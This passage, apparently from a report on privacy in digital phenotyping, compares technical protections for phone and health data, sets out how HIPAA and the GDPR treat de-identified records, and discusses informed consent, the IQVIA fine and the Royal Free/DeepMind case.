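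This division fails once a phone averages many weeks. Cryptography can also combine the updates so that the server sees only their sum. Neither measure protects the finished model, which may still reveal who was in the training data. Other participants can also be a threat. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis and colleagues cite work by Hitaj and co-authors on active attacks against neural networks that several parties train together.

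Relapse prediction needs movement data from patients' phones and admission records from hospitals. Training across clinics that have already linked the two for their own patients is therefore easier than training across phones. It would give the model more relapses to learn from without any clinic sharing its patient records. But the researchers can't inspect the other clinics' records, so errors such as a duplicated patient or a wrong admission date are harder to find.

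### Secure research environments

A secure research environment lets researchers log in to the holder's computers, view and analyse individual records there, and take away only results that the holder has checked. If the environment has no connection to the web, it also blocks the kind of AI agent that named 18 of 43 Swiss volunteers, because the agent needs both the trace and a search engine.

Controlled access is only as good as the checks on what leaves, as UK Biobank found when sellers exported participants' records disguised as results. Genuine results can also reveal information about a person. Suppose a researcher exports a count of nine patients under forty who had an admission for mania, and later a count of eight that excludes the residents of one village. If only one patient under forty lives in that village, the two counts together reveal that person's admission. Trained models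 are even harder to check, because a person can't see a patient's history in a model's weights even if the model has memorised it. An authorised researcher may also recognise someone in the data.

Guan and colleagues' own study shows that researchers can do useful work under strict access controls. Flowminder, the organisation that held the phone records, computed the totals on the data provider's server and gave the researchers only these totals and 50 individual traces, with the places and hours shuffled by a secret key. This was enough to test the attack because the researchers knew exactly which calculations they needed. A team still exploring which features precede relapse would have to keep going back to the data holder. Seven years passed between Xu's attack and its public re-run, which suggests that restricted access also makes errors harder to catch.

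### The case for judging risk in context

Gadotti and colleagues describe a long-running debate between "formalists", who want guarantees that hold against any attacker, and "pragmatists", who judge the risk of a particular release to particular people. Pragmatists rely on contracts, access controls and security as well as changes to the data. Researchers such as El Emam take this risk-based view of de-identification.

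The tests above support part of the pragmatists' case. Noise strong enough to protect a person's whole year of data makes detailed counts useless, and researchers can't train a relapse model on totals. Some clinical questions need individual records, and a contract with a known hospital excludes many of the attackers that a formal guarantee must allow for. The review *Evaluation and utilisation of privacy enhancing technologies* calls anonymisation by far the most mature technology it examined, and says that data holders need to tailor it to the context and the risks. The pragmatists also have a practical reason, because according to *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility*, researchers who want to reuse pseudonymised trial data in the EU have to inform the patients again, which is slow and difficult for everyone involved.

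This argument is strong for a hospital table with a few coarse columns but weak for a location trace that anyone can download, because the holder can't estimate what attackers know or recall the file when attackers get better tools. Farzanehfar and colleagues suggest that new standards might ban the uncontrolled release of de-identified individual records. A pragmatist could accept such a ban for traces, since control over access is central to the risk-based approach. It is harder to agree on how much a data holder may rely on contracts and access controls when the data themselves would identify people.

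| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser places and times | Matches based on a few vague memories | Matches based on more points; inference from a sequence | Loses short trips and exact time at home |
| Totals | Reading off one person's row | Membership inference; partial recovery of paths | Can't train a model that needs individual patients |
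| Hiding small totals | Membership inference, if the cut-off is high | Membership inference, if the cut-off is low | A high cut-off removed 99% of non-zero totals |
| Differential privacy for a visit or day | Confident claims about that visit or day | Habits and membership, which add up over time | Moderate for large groups, severe for small ones |
| Differential privacy for a person | Confident claims about anyone's presence, up to the limit set by ε | Findings about the population that also apply to the person | Small for a few statistics, ruinous for a year of hourly counts |
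| Blurred real traces | Some linking by programs trained on real traces | Membership inference, up to 98.5% accurate | Many implausible traces; poor predictions |
| Traces generated from noise | Direct copying of an input trace | Memorised training data; privacy largely untested | Poor predictions in the Beijing test |
| Federated learning | Central collection of raw records | Leaks from updates and from the finished model | Errors are harder to find; phones lack admission dates |
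| Secure research environment | Routine copying and linking to outside data | Misuse by insiders; disguised exports; revealing results and models | Slower work; outsiders can't easily check findings |

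## When the law treats data as anonymous

Privacy law restricts what a clinic may do with a patient file only while the law treats it as information about identifiable people. In the United States, this depends mainly on who holds the data and which values they have removed. In the EU, it depends on whether a holder could realistically identify the people in the data. The GDPR can therefore fully regulate phone data that HIPAA does not cover.

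### Two ways to satisfy HIPAA

HIPAA's privacy rule gives data holders two ways to de-identify health records, which the US health department (HHS) explains in its guidance. Under one of them, Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier. Most are names, contact details or numbers that can be traced to a person, such as medical record numbers, device serial numbers and IP addresses.

The items on places and dates reduce the usefulness of passive data the most. The holder must delete every location more precise than a state, including coordinates, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder may keep only the year of any date connected with a person. A location fix from a Boston hospital on 3 June 2025 becomes ZIP prefix 021 and the year 2025, as does every other fix from a patient who spent that year in the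 area. No model could detect from such a file that a patient had begun to stay at home.

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS does not count general awareness of re-identification studies as actual knowledge, so a hospital whose staff had read all the experiments on location traces could still rely on the list.

The list also suits tabular records better than sensor signals. It includes fingerprints, voiceprints and any other unique identifying characteristic, but does not mention heartbeats or gait. A hospital could read it as allowing the release of raw ECGs, even though software can identify patients from them.

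The other route, Expert Determination, requires someone with experience of statistical methods to find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis, but HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Records that keep exact dates or locations can qualify only by this route. The records in *Dinerstein v. Google*, for example, kept their dates of service, so they could not have met Safe Harbor.

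Because the test depends on the anticipated recipient, an expert could approve a file for a research team on a locked platform but reject the same file for public download. Pragmatists in the debate over de-identification think about risk in a similar way.

Once data are de-identified by either route, HIPAA no longer restricts their use or disclosure, although HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. If a hospital re-identifies a patient in its own de-identified file, HIPAA protects the record again. A recipient not covered by HIPAA could re-identify the same patient without violating it.

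### Data that HIPAA never covered

HIPAA applies only to health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, providers that bill electronically, and the business associates that handle patient data for any of these. Companies that make mood-tracking apps or sports watches usually fall outside these groups. HIPAA therefore covers a heart-rate record in a hospital's files but not the same record on the watchmaker's server. It does not require the watchmaker to remove the identifiers it lists, or to have an expert assess the risk of re-identification, before selling the record.

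Consumer-protection law still applies, as the FTC's cases against location brokers showed, and some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health data that companies collect outside HIPAA, including precise locations that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care. A company needs consent to collect more data than a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. The act exempts data only if nobody could reasonably link them to a person or to a device linked to that person. A trace filed under a phone's advertising ID would therefore not be exempt, even without a name. To qualify for the exemption, the company must also promise publicly not to re-identify the data and bind any recipient to the same promise.

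California's Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses, has a similar definition and treats location data accurate to within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) as sensitive. California also forbids anyone to re-identify patient data de-identified under HIPAA, with exceptions including research and commissioned tests. This ban partly closes the gap HIPAA leaves when data reach a recipient it does not cover.

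### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR applies to both hospitals and smartwatch makers. Data are personal if someone could identify the person they relate to by "means reasonably likely to be used". According to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, the EU's Court of Justice has explained this phrase mostly by what it excludes. A method does not count if it is impossible in practice, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law prohibits it. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.

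In September 2025 the court applied this test to coded data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies use personal data. They said the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

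The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but could be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying who wrote them. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this "relative" approach with an absolute one, under which data would be personal if anyone could identify the people in them.

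The SRB still lost on the point the complaint raised. When an organisation collects people's data, it has to tell them who will receive it, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB. A clinic that plans to send coded traces to a research institute would also have to tell its patients about the institute, even if the institute could never identify them.

### Whose abilities count

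The EDPB's draft, adopted on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion, turns the court's test into a procedure. The data holder first works out whose ability to identify people matters. If a company analyses records on a hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability matters, so the records are personal for both. If an independent institute receives the records for its own research, whether they are personal for the institute depends on its own ability to identify people.

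However, if the institute is likely to pass the data on, and nobody can rule out that the next recipient could identify people, the EDPB treats the data as personal for both the institute and the recipient.

The draft's list of people who might identify someone includes friends, colleagues, neighbours, journalists, rogue employees and criminals. Anna's colleague therefore counts if she could get hold of the file. The EDPB warns against assuming that such people lack a motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It lets a data holder assume that people will obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. Under the draft, a contract does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. Pragmatists such as El Emam would give contracts more weight, but UK Biobank's contracts did not keep participants' records off a marketplace,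 which supports the EDPB's caution.

### Three tests

The holder then applies three criteria to the data.

*No Record Isolation* means that no combination of values in the file belongs to only one person. A year-long location trace will nearly always fail this test. El Emam's objection to unicity applies here too, since a person can be unique in a file without being unique in the country. The EDPB allows for this by treating a failure as a reason for further analysis, which may still show that the data is anonymous.

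*No Linkage* concerns whether someone could match a record to other information about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey without demographic columns would probably pass, because nobody else has recorded those answers. The draft cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on Netflix ratings as a warning that errors in the data may not prevent a match. Phone traces do badly on this test because mobile operators, app companies and brokers hold other traces of the same people.

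*No Inference* means that nobody can draw a "specific" and "meaningful" conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the released data rather than general knowledge. To check this, the holder can prepare the release twice, once with a person's records and once without them. If someone could draw the same conclusion from both versions, the conclusion did not come from that person's records.

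The comparison resembles differential privacy, but the EDPB sets no numerical limit such as ε. Like NIST, the EDPB accepts inferences about Anna that rest only on a study's general findings. But if someone could work out from the released file that she took part, that would probably violate the criterion, because it would reveal her diagnosis. The same reasoning applies to trained models, and the EDPB mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous ones.

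Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, the holder has to examine whether the failure would let someone distinguish a person from others and treat that person differently. A method that works on even one person in a large dataset makes the dataset personal if the attacker can be reasonably confident of the answer. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of many guesses is right, and the EDPB does not count this as identification.

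This makes precision legally important. In the US test of Safe Harbor, the team needed the hospital to tell it which of its matches were correct, so its two successes might not count. The AI agents in the Swiss experiment were right about nearly every name they gave, so their matches are much harder to dismiss as guesses.

### A cautious approach and a full one

A holder can apply the tests in two ways. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences between potential attackers and counts any method that would work for anyone. This errs towards treating anonymous data as personal. In the contextual approach, the holder considers what each relevant person or organisation could do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the holder may wrongly call data anonymous because it has overlooked someone's abilities. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to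 the contextual one if the data fail the simplified one.

One example of the contextual approach is less convincing than the rest. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode. Anyone who knew that a certain person was in the table could look up that person's diagnosis. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that patients' friends or relatives would then receive it, so it leaves them out of the assessment. But the institute cannot control who sees a leaked file, and the UK Biobank listings were on a consumer website open to anyone. The EDPB adds that such conclusions need careful reasoning, and this one would need evidence about how health files leak and who obtains them.

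### Location tracks and AI agents

In Example 15, the draft's closest example to digital phenotyping, a company removes all direct identifiers from a mobile app's precise location data and arranges the data into 24-hour tracks. Every weekday, the tracks show one user in the same residential building from 20:00 to 08:00 and in the same commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00. Anyone can infer the user's home and work addresses and add them to the record, so the EDPB considers the inference specific and meaningful.

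The example does not cover whether the company could fix the problem by deleting the night-time data. Krumm's tests on GPS data from cars suggest that the company would also have to delete every point in a wide area around each home.

The EDPB also doubts that cost offers much protection. It notes that most known re-identification methods run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, and that finding the auxiliary information is usually harder. It expects AI, "especially agentic AI", to reduce the cost of both. The Swiss experiment supports this, since a couple of dollars per attempt is hard to call disproportionate effort. Anonymous data become personal again if identification becomes realistic, so a data holder who concluded in 2020 that nobody would bother to search the web for each person in a file should now repeat the assessment. The EDPB recommends doing so periodically.

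The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and will next consider them and adopt a final version. Based on earlier guidelines, Sidley expects the final version to keep a substantial part of the draft's text.

### The fine on IQVIA

IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of an international health-data group, kept a database on about one million patients of 800 general practitioners and used it for studies, some of them for drug companies. The company maintained that the data were anonymous. The Italian data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, disagreed in its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026* (2026) and fined the company €7 million, according to the EDPB's official summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

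Each patient had an unchanging code that linked diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations to year of birth, sex and location data. The Garante found that this combination could single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also directly identified about 3,370 patients and contained health data on about 3,080 of them. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) explains that doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and the extraction software did not remove them.

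Hennis reports that IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the risk as low, and that one of them, based on k-anonymity, gave a final risk value of 3. If the 3 refers to groups of three patients, the grouping would protect them only against an attacker who knew nothing beyond the attributes in the assessment. The records went back to 2001, and few patients have the same dated prescriptions as anyone else over two decades. The Garante likewise objected that k-anonymity covers only a subset of the attributes, and that hashing a patient number does not make the record any less unique.

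IQVIA also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, presenting itself as a partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. In Hennis's account, the Garante rejected this because IQVIA had chosen the software, paid for it and owned the database. The company was therefore responsible for the data from the moment the software collected it in the doctor's practice, and could not claim to be an outside recipient of coded data. A digital-health company that designs the app, the coding and the upload will also find it hard to use *EDPS v SRB* to argue that it merely receives its users' data.

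Hennis writes that a dataset is not anonymous if it fails any one of the older tests of singling out, linkage and inference. The EDPB's draft is more lenient because it allows further analysis after a dataset fails a test. This leniency would probably not have helped IQVIA, since its database contained patients' names.

The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to make the database comply with the GDPR if it wants to continue, unless the doctors anonymise the records themselves under safeguards set by the authority. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal. In a separate case in May, France's authority fined another IQVIA company €5 million over its management of two health data warehouses, according to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026).

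### The proposed new definition

The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding that data are not personal for a holder who cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The first half of the proposal resembles the court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but the second conflicts with the EDPB's draft, under which data are personal for a holder likely to pass them to someone who can identify people. Under the Commission's wording, an institute could treat coded phone data as anonymous until it sent them to a company that held the same data under customers' names.

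The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, national governments kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. For now, the court's case law governs how far one holder can treat data as anonymous when another cannot.

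### The bipolar study under both systems

Suppose first that the clinic with 150 bipolar patients is in Boston and bills insurers electronically.

1. The clinic is a provider that HIPAA covers, and its file connects phone data with patients' care. The file is protected health information from the start.
2. The code P-0417 may stay if the clinic assigned it at random and keeps the key to itself. HIPAA does not allow a code derived from information about the patient, such as a hashed record number.
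3. The coordinates, timestamps and admission dates fail Safe Harbor. The clinic can reduce them to area and year, which ruins the file for predicting relapse, or ask an expert.
4. An expert could hardly call the risk very small if anyone could download the traces, but might approve them for a named team on a locked platform.
5. The clinic could instead release ten weekly features for each patient, with weeks numbered from enrolment and a label for whether an admission followed. None of the 18 items clearly covers minutes of late-night screen use, so Safe Harbor arguably lets the clinic publish this file, along with each patient's sex and year of birth.

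Now move the same clinic to Milan.

1. The clinic holds the key, so the coded file is personal data for the clinic.
2. If it publishes the file, the abilities of everyone who might download it count, including patients' colleagues and companies with phone data of their own.
3. The full traces fail all three of the EDPB's tests. They are unique, other companies hold matching traces, and they show where people live. They are personal data for practically anyone who has them.
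4. The weekly features give each patient 520 numbers, which nobody else is likely to share in full. A company that records the same people's movements and screen use under their names could compute similar numbers, match them and learn who has bipolar disorder. The published file is therefore probably personal data too.
5. Sex and year of birth are enough to expose some patients. If the patients' birth years are spread evenly over forty years, with equal numbers of men and women, there are 80 combinations. The chance that none of the other 149 patients shares a given patient's combination is (79/80)^149, or 15%, so about 23 patients would be unique. A colleague who knew that one of them had joined the study could find that person's row and see the admissions.

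The Milan clinic might give the weekly features to an independent institute instead of publishing them. If the institute has no named phone data, does not know who enrolled and is unlikely to pass the file on, the features could be anonymous for the institute but still personal for the clinic, as in *EDPS v SRB*. Full traces would be harder to treat as anonymous, because a researcher could read a home address off the screen and look it up on another device.

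| Data and who receives them | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces and admission dates, for anyone | Protected health information | Personal |
| Full traces, for a team on a locked platform | De-identified if an expert finds the risk very small | Probably personal |
| Weekly features with sex and birth year, for anyone | Arguably de-identified under Safe Harbor | Probably personal |
| Weekly features, for an independent institute | Arguably de-identified under Safe Harbor | Personal for the clinic, possibly anonymous for the institute |
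| One yearly count with noise added | Not individually identifiable | Anonymous |
| Traces that an app company collects from its own customers | Usually outside HIPAA | Personal |

The two systems also respond differently as re-identification improves. Safe Harbor is a fixed list, so the weekly file would still meet it in ten years unless the clinic learned that the data could identify someone. Under the GDPR, the institute in Milan would have to stop treating its copy as anonymous once the institute could realistically identify a patient from it. It would then need a legal basis for using the data, possibly years after the patients had agreed to take part.

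## Where informed consent strains

Anna joined the invented bipolar study by reading a form, asking a nurse some questions and signing. In research ethics, a signature counts as valid consent only under certain conditions, of which Martinez-Martin and colleagues give three: researchers disclose the relevant information, the participant understands it, and the choice is voluntary. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) explains that when researchers rely on consent under the GDPR, it must also cover one or more specific purposes. Participants can normally withdraw.

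Many accounts date the requirement for informed consent to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the medical atrocities of the Second World War. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016) reports that Prussian directives contained an early version in 1891. Informed consent suits an experiment on a person's body because a doctor can describe the procedure and its known risks beforehand, but passive data can lead to new findings and risks years after the person has signed.

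Suppose Anna's consent form described collecting a year of phone data for a model to predict relapse. The clinic then links the data to her full hospital record and passes the coded file to a research institute. Three years later, the institute uses the alcohol-related diagnoses in those records to train a second model, which estimates from phone data whether someone drinks heavily.

### What the clinic could not tell her

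Martinez-Martin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the digital-phenotyping company Mindstrong Health, set out what people need to know. The list includes who collects the data, where they are stored, who will have access, what inferences could be drawn and how likely those inferences are to be wrong. Anna's clinic could answer the questions about collection and storage, but it could not have told her about the drinking model because nobody had thought of it.

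Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that consent cannot solve this problem, because much of the value of large datasets comes from uses nobody anticipated. They also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out details that matter, while a complete one would confuse even an expert. The clinic could have asked Anna to agree to "future health research", but she would have agreed without knowing what that research would include.

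The risk of re-identification is equally hard to disclose, because it depends on other people's data and tools. A clinic writing its form in 2020 could honestly have said that putting a name to a trace would take a skilled person some effort. By 2026, AI agents could often do it cheaply and without supervision, even though Anna's file would have been the same. An accurate form would have said that the risk was uncertain, might grow and could outlast the clinic's control of the data, but that gives a patient little to weigh against the benefits.

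Participants may not understand even accurate information. Silverman (2021), who chairs a research ethics board in Boston, points out in *Unique Challenges to Informed Consent in Deep Phenotyping Research* that many people don't know what their phones already collect. He recommends teaching participants the basics before they sign. If a study uses a commercial app, he wants the consent form to summarise the app's terms in about three plain sentences, since most people don't read them. Those terms may also include waivers of legal rights that are generally not allowed in a research consent form.

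Participants would notice if a study added a blood test, but not if researchers moved their data or began using it differently, so Silverman thinks studies that collect passive data need to ask for consent again, often. *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (2023), by an expert working group, notes that participants can sign once for months of continuous recording and may, after a while, go back to behaving as they did before. Researchers want this because it makes the data realistic, but it also means that participants may no longer have the study in mind when their phones record something they would rather keep private.

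### Facts she never disclosed

The working group imagines a study of young adults that combines location, messages, web searches and heart rate. The researchers expect to learn about participants' moods, and also who has been using illegal drugs, having sex, buying alcohol, driving while drunk or thinking about suicide. Participants who would have refused to answer questions about these things may reveal the answers by carrying a phone. Such findings could lead to prosecution, involuntary hospital treatment or a visit from the police.

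An inference can also be wrong. Suppose the institute applies its drinking model to 1,000 people, 100 of whom drink heavily. If the model flags 80% of the heavy drinkers and 10% of everyone else, it flags 80 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so more than half of the people it flags are not heavy drinkers. Someone who works in a bar could easily be flagged wrongly. Anna's clinic could not have warned her about this error rate, because the model did not exist when she signed.

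People who refuse to take part can still have facts inferred about them from other people's data. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of Target, an American retailer, which studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-shower registry, then looked for the same patterns among other customers to find those who were probably pregnant. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's disclosures expose everyone who resembles them. Refusing consent protects people less as the consenting group becomes more representative of the population.

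An insurer could also run the drinking model on the phone data of a man who had declined to join the bipolar study. His refusal keeps his record out of the clinic's file, but only rules on how insurers may use such models could protect him from the inference.

### People who never signed

A phone also collects data about people other than its owner. Anna's call log shows when her sister rang and for how long. An app that detects nearby phones over Bluetooth can show who was in the same room. The working group gives the examples of Bluetooth data that place a participant's contacts at a site of illegal drug use and an email in which someone outside the study appears to make a threat.

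Asking all the patients' contacts for consent would be impractical and could do harm. If each of the 150 patients was in touch with 60 people during the year, the clinic would have to contact up to 9,000 people. Each request would also reveal to the recipient that someone they knew was in a study of bipolar disorder.

US research rules do not clearly exclude such contacts. They define a human subject partly as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, and the definition does not require the person to have enrolled. If the clinic stores the sister's number and call times, she is arguably a human subject. The clinic could avoid most of the problem if the app counted calls and contacts on the phone itself and uploaded only the totals. The working group recommends that researchers and ethics boards include harm to third parties when they weigh a study's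 risks and benefits, much as genetics researchers have to consider a participant's relatives.

### Consent that varies with the illness

Bipolar disorder can affect the capacity to consent. Martinez-Martin and colleagues note that people who accept monitoring when they are well may find it more distressing during delusions, anxiety or psychosis. They suggest telling patients that they can stop the monitoring whenever they like.

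If Anna switches off the app during a manic week, the clinic can't easily tell whether she has reconsidered or is acting on a symptom. Stopping the recording is safer, because continuing over her objection could do more harm than losing a week of data. But that week may be one of the few that show what mania looks like. The clinic could ask her beforehand, while she is well, what she would want. If she offered during mania to share all her messages, the clinic should wait and ask again later. Even then, she might not realise she had been unwell, because few patients recognise their past manic episodes.

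Silverman recommends assessing capacity throughout a long study of severe mental illness and renewing consent when necessary. This approach works best for illnesses that come and go. In Alzheimer's disease, lost capacity tends not to return, so a later conversation about consent may be less useful than an early one. *Ethics in digital phenotyping* (Dino, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers can't assume these patients have capacity, and that they will probably also have a limited understanding of the results.

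Capacity alone does not make a choice voluntary. Anna may worry that her psychiatrist will be disappointed if she leaves the study. Martinez-Martin and colleagues say that patients need to know whether stopping would reduce their care, raise their costs or change their relationship with the clinician. They see a greater risk of coercion in workplaces and the armed forces. Nobody asked for Anna's consent to the drinking model, so she was not pressured to give it.

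### Withdrawing from a trained model

The protocol of *The Dialogue study* (2025), a Danish trial of virtual-reality therapy for eating disorders, shows how limited withdrawal can be. Participants may leave at any time, and before publication they can have their data deleted as long as the data can still be linked to them, for instance through a code. They can no longer withdraw their data once the researchers have anonymised them or shared them with others in de-identified form.

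On similar terms, Anna could have her rows deleted at the clinic but not at the institute. Deletion would not change models already trained on her data. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (2026) holds that the GDPR's right to erasure extends to such models. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (2026) treats this as a separate question whose answer depends on the context. It adds that opting out under the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for reusing health records, stops future uses of a patient's data but does not remove the data from models already trained.

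The surest way to remove Anna's influence is to retrain the model without her data. For a model with ten weekly features and 150 patients, this would take seconds on an ordinary computer. The clinic would also have to test the new model and replace every copy of the old one, which could take much longer. Retraining a large neural network takes far more computation. Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining, but often only approximately. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* (2026) reports that nobody has yet validated these methods for governing medical AI. It recommends that consent forms at least say that withdrawn data will be left out of future training and that the current model will stay as it is.

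Removing a patient's data can itself reveal information about them. Suppose the clinic publishes its patients' average late-night screen time, which is 1.2000 hours for all 150 patients and 1.1846 hours without Anna. Anyone who has both figures can calculate Anna's own average as 150 × 1.2000 − 149 × 1.1846, or about 3.5 hours. Two versions of a trained model, one with her data and one without, also differ because of her data, but they are harder to compare.

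How much this matters depends on why she wants to leave. She may worry that someone could use the model to find out she took part. That risk is small for most patients but high for a few, and she can't tell which group she is in. If she instead objects to a model that labels people as drinkers, withdrawing can't give her what she wants, because removing one patient in 150 will hardly change what the model does.

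### How removing names removes the need for consent

The institute would probably not have needed Anna's consent under US research rules. These rules protect human subjects, and under guidance that HHS issued in 2018, research on coded data does not count as involving human subjects if the researchers cannot readily ascertain who the people are. A common way to meet this condition is for the institute to agree with the clinic not to receive the key to the code while the patients are alive. An ethics board does not have to review that agreement.

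Lawyers distinguish this from a formal exemption because the research falls outside the rules altogether. The rules therefore require neither the patients' consent nor an ethics board's review. The table applies the guidance to the invented study.

| What happens to the data | Does it count as research on human subjects? |
|---|---|
| The clinic collects phone data from Anna and analyses them after deleting her name | Yes |
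| The clinic gives the institute a coded file and does nothing else | No |
| The institute trains a model and has agreed never to receive the key | No, unless it can readily identify people in some other way |
| A psychiatrist from the clinic helps to interpret the institute's results | Yes, for that part of the work |
| An analyst at the institute discovers who Anna is | Yes, from then on |

If an analyst identified Anna, the institute would normally need an ethics board's review and either her consent or the board's permission to proceed without it. This gives researchers a reason not to find out how identifiable their data are. If an institute tested its traces with AI agents and obtained a few dozen names, its project would become subject to these requirements.

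The condition, read literally, may already exclude location traces, because if an agent can often name someone for a couple of dollars, a researcher can arguably ascertain that person's identity readily. But all three of the guidance's examples of adequate protection concern access to the key, and a trace can identify a patient without it. The guidance also accepts codes derived from identifying information, which HIPAA does not. A code made by plain hashing of a hospital number could therefore pass, even though plain hashing exposed New York's taxi drivers.

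Weak de-identification thus harms Anna by leaving her identifiable and by denying her the chance to refuse, because the rules treat the data as if nobody could identify her.

The meaning of "identifiable" can change. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, notes in *The changing definition of identifiable* that federal agencies must review the concept at least every four years, so data outside the rules today may come under them later. HHS also recommends that researchers not decide for themselves whether their work involves human subjects. These safeguards may not apply to a company that pays for its own research, because the guidance covers work that HHS conducts or supports.

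### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Hospitals can also share data without asking patients for consent, even when it still includes their names. In autumn 2015, the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The records were not passive data, and DeepMind said Streams used no machine learning, so the case is better evidence about reuse and notice than about model training.

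Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, report that the hospitals neither told these patients nor asked for their explicit consent. The data covered five years of admissions and blood tests. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held, and *New Scientist* revealed the scale two months later. The contract also allowed much more than a kidney app. It mentioned tools for detecting and diagnosing a range of conditions, and did not rule out AI.

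The Royal Free relied on implied consent for direct care when it shared patient records with DeepMind. Doctors send blood to a laboratory without asking the patient to sign a form, because the patient expects the laboratory to see the sample, and the Royal Free argued that sharing the records was similar. But by its own figures, acute kidney injury affected a little over one in six in-patients. Powles and Hodson acknowledge that an app that monitors patients has to cover more people than will fall ill, but the file also included people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospitals or had died.

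The Royal Free maintains that it shared the data only to test the app's clinical safety, according to Taylor and Wilson's (2020) correction to *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, nevertheless announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospitals had failed to comply with data-protection law and that patients would not reasonably have expected their data to be used this way. The ICO asked the Royal Free to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit.

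The audit led to a further disagreement over whose point of view decides whether a hospital has breached patient confidentiality. The auditors, the law firm Linklaters, judged this by the clinician's conscience. Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data, rejected this approach in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use* (2019) and argued for judging it by what patients would reasonably expect. Her test suits data reuse better, since a well-meaning doctor could justify almost any transfer on grounds of conscience.

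In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (2017), DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had done too little to inform patients. It also reported that the ICO had found the hospitals to be in control of the data throughout, and that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day. The hospitals completed the changes the ICO had asked for.

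The patients received no compensation. Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million, and the appeal court dismissed the claim in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). According to 11KBW (2024), whose barristers represented Prismall, the claim failed because it had to succeed for every member of the group, while a person's expectation of privacy depends on individual circumstances. Someone with a minor injury and someone with a psychiatric admission would have different cases. In the United States, Dinerstein's suit against Google had also failed, for other reasons.

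In the Royal Free case, unlike Anna's, the hospitals and DeepMind had written down their purposes before the data was transferred, so they could have told patients what they planned. Unpredictable future uses make consent difficult, but they do not excuse an organisation from telling patients about uses it has already agreed to in a contract.

### Is consent the right safeguard?

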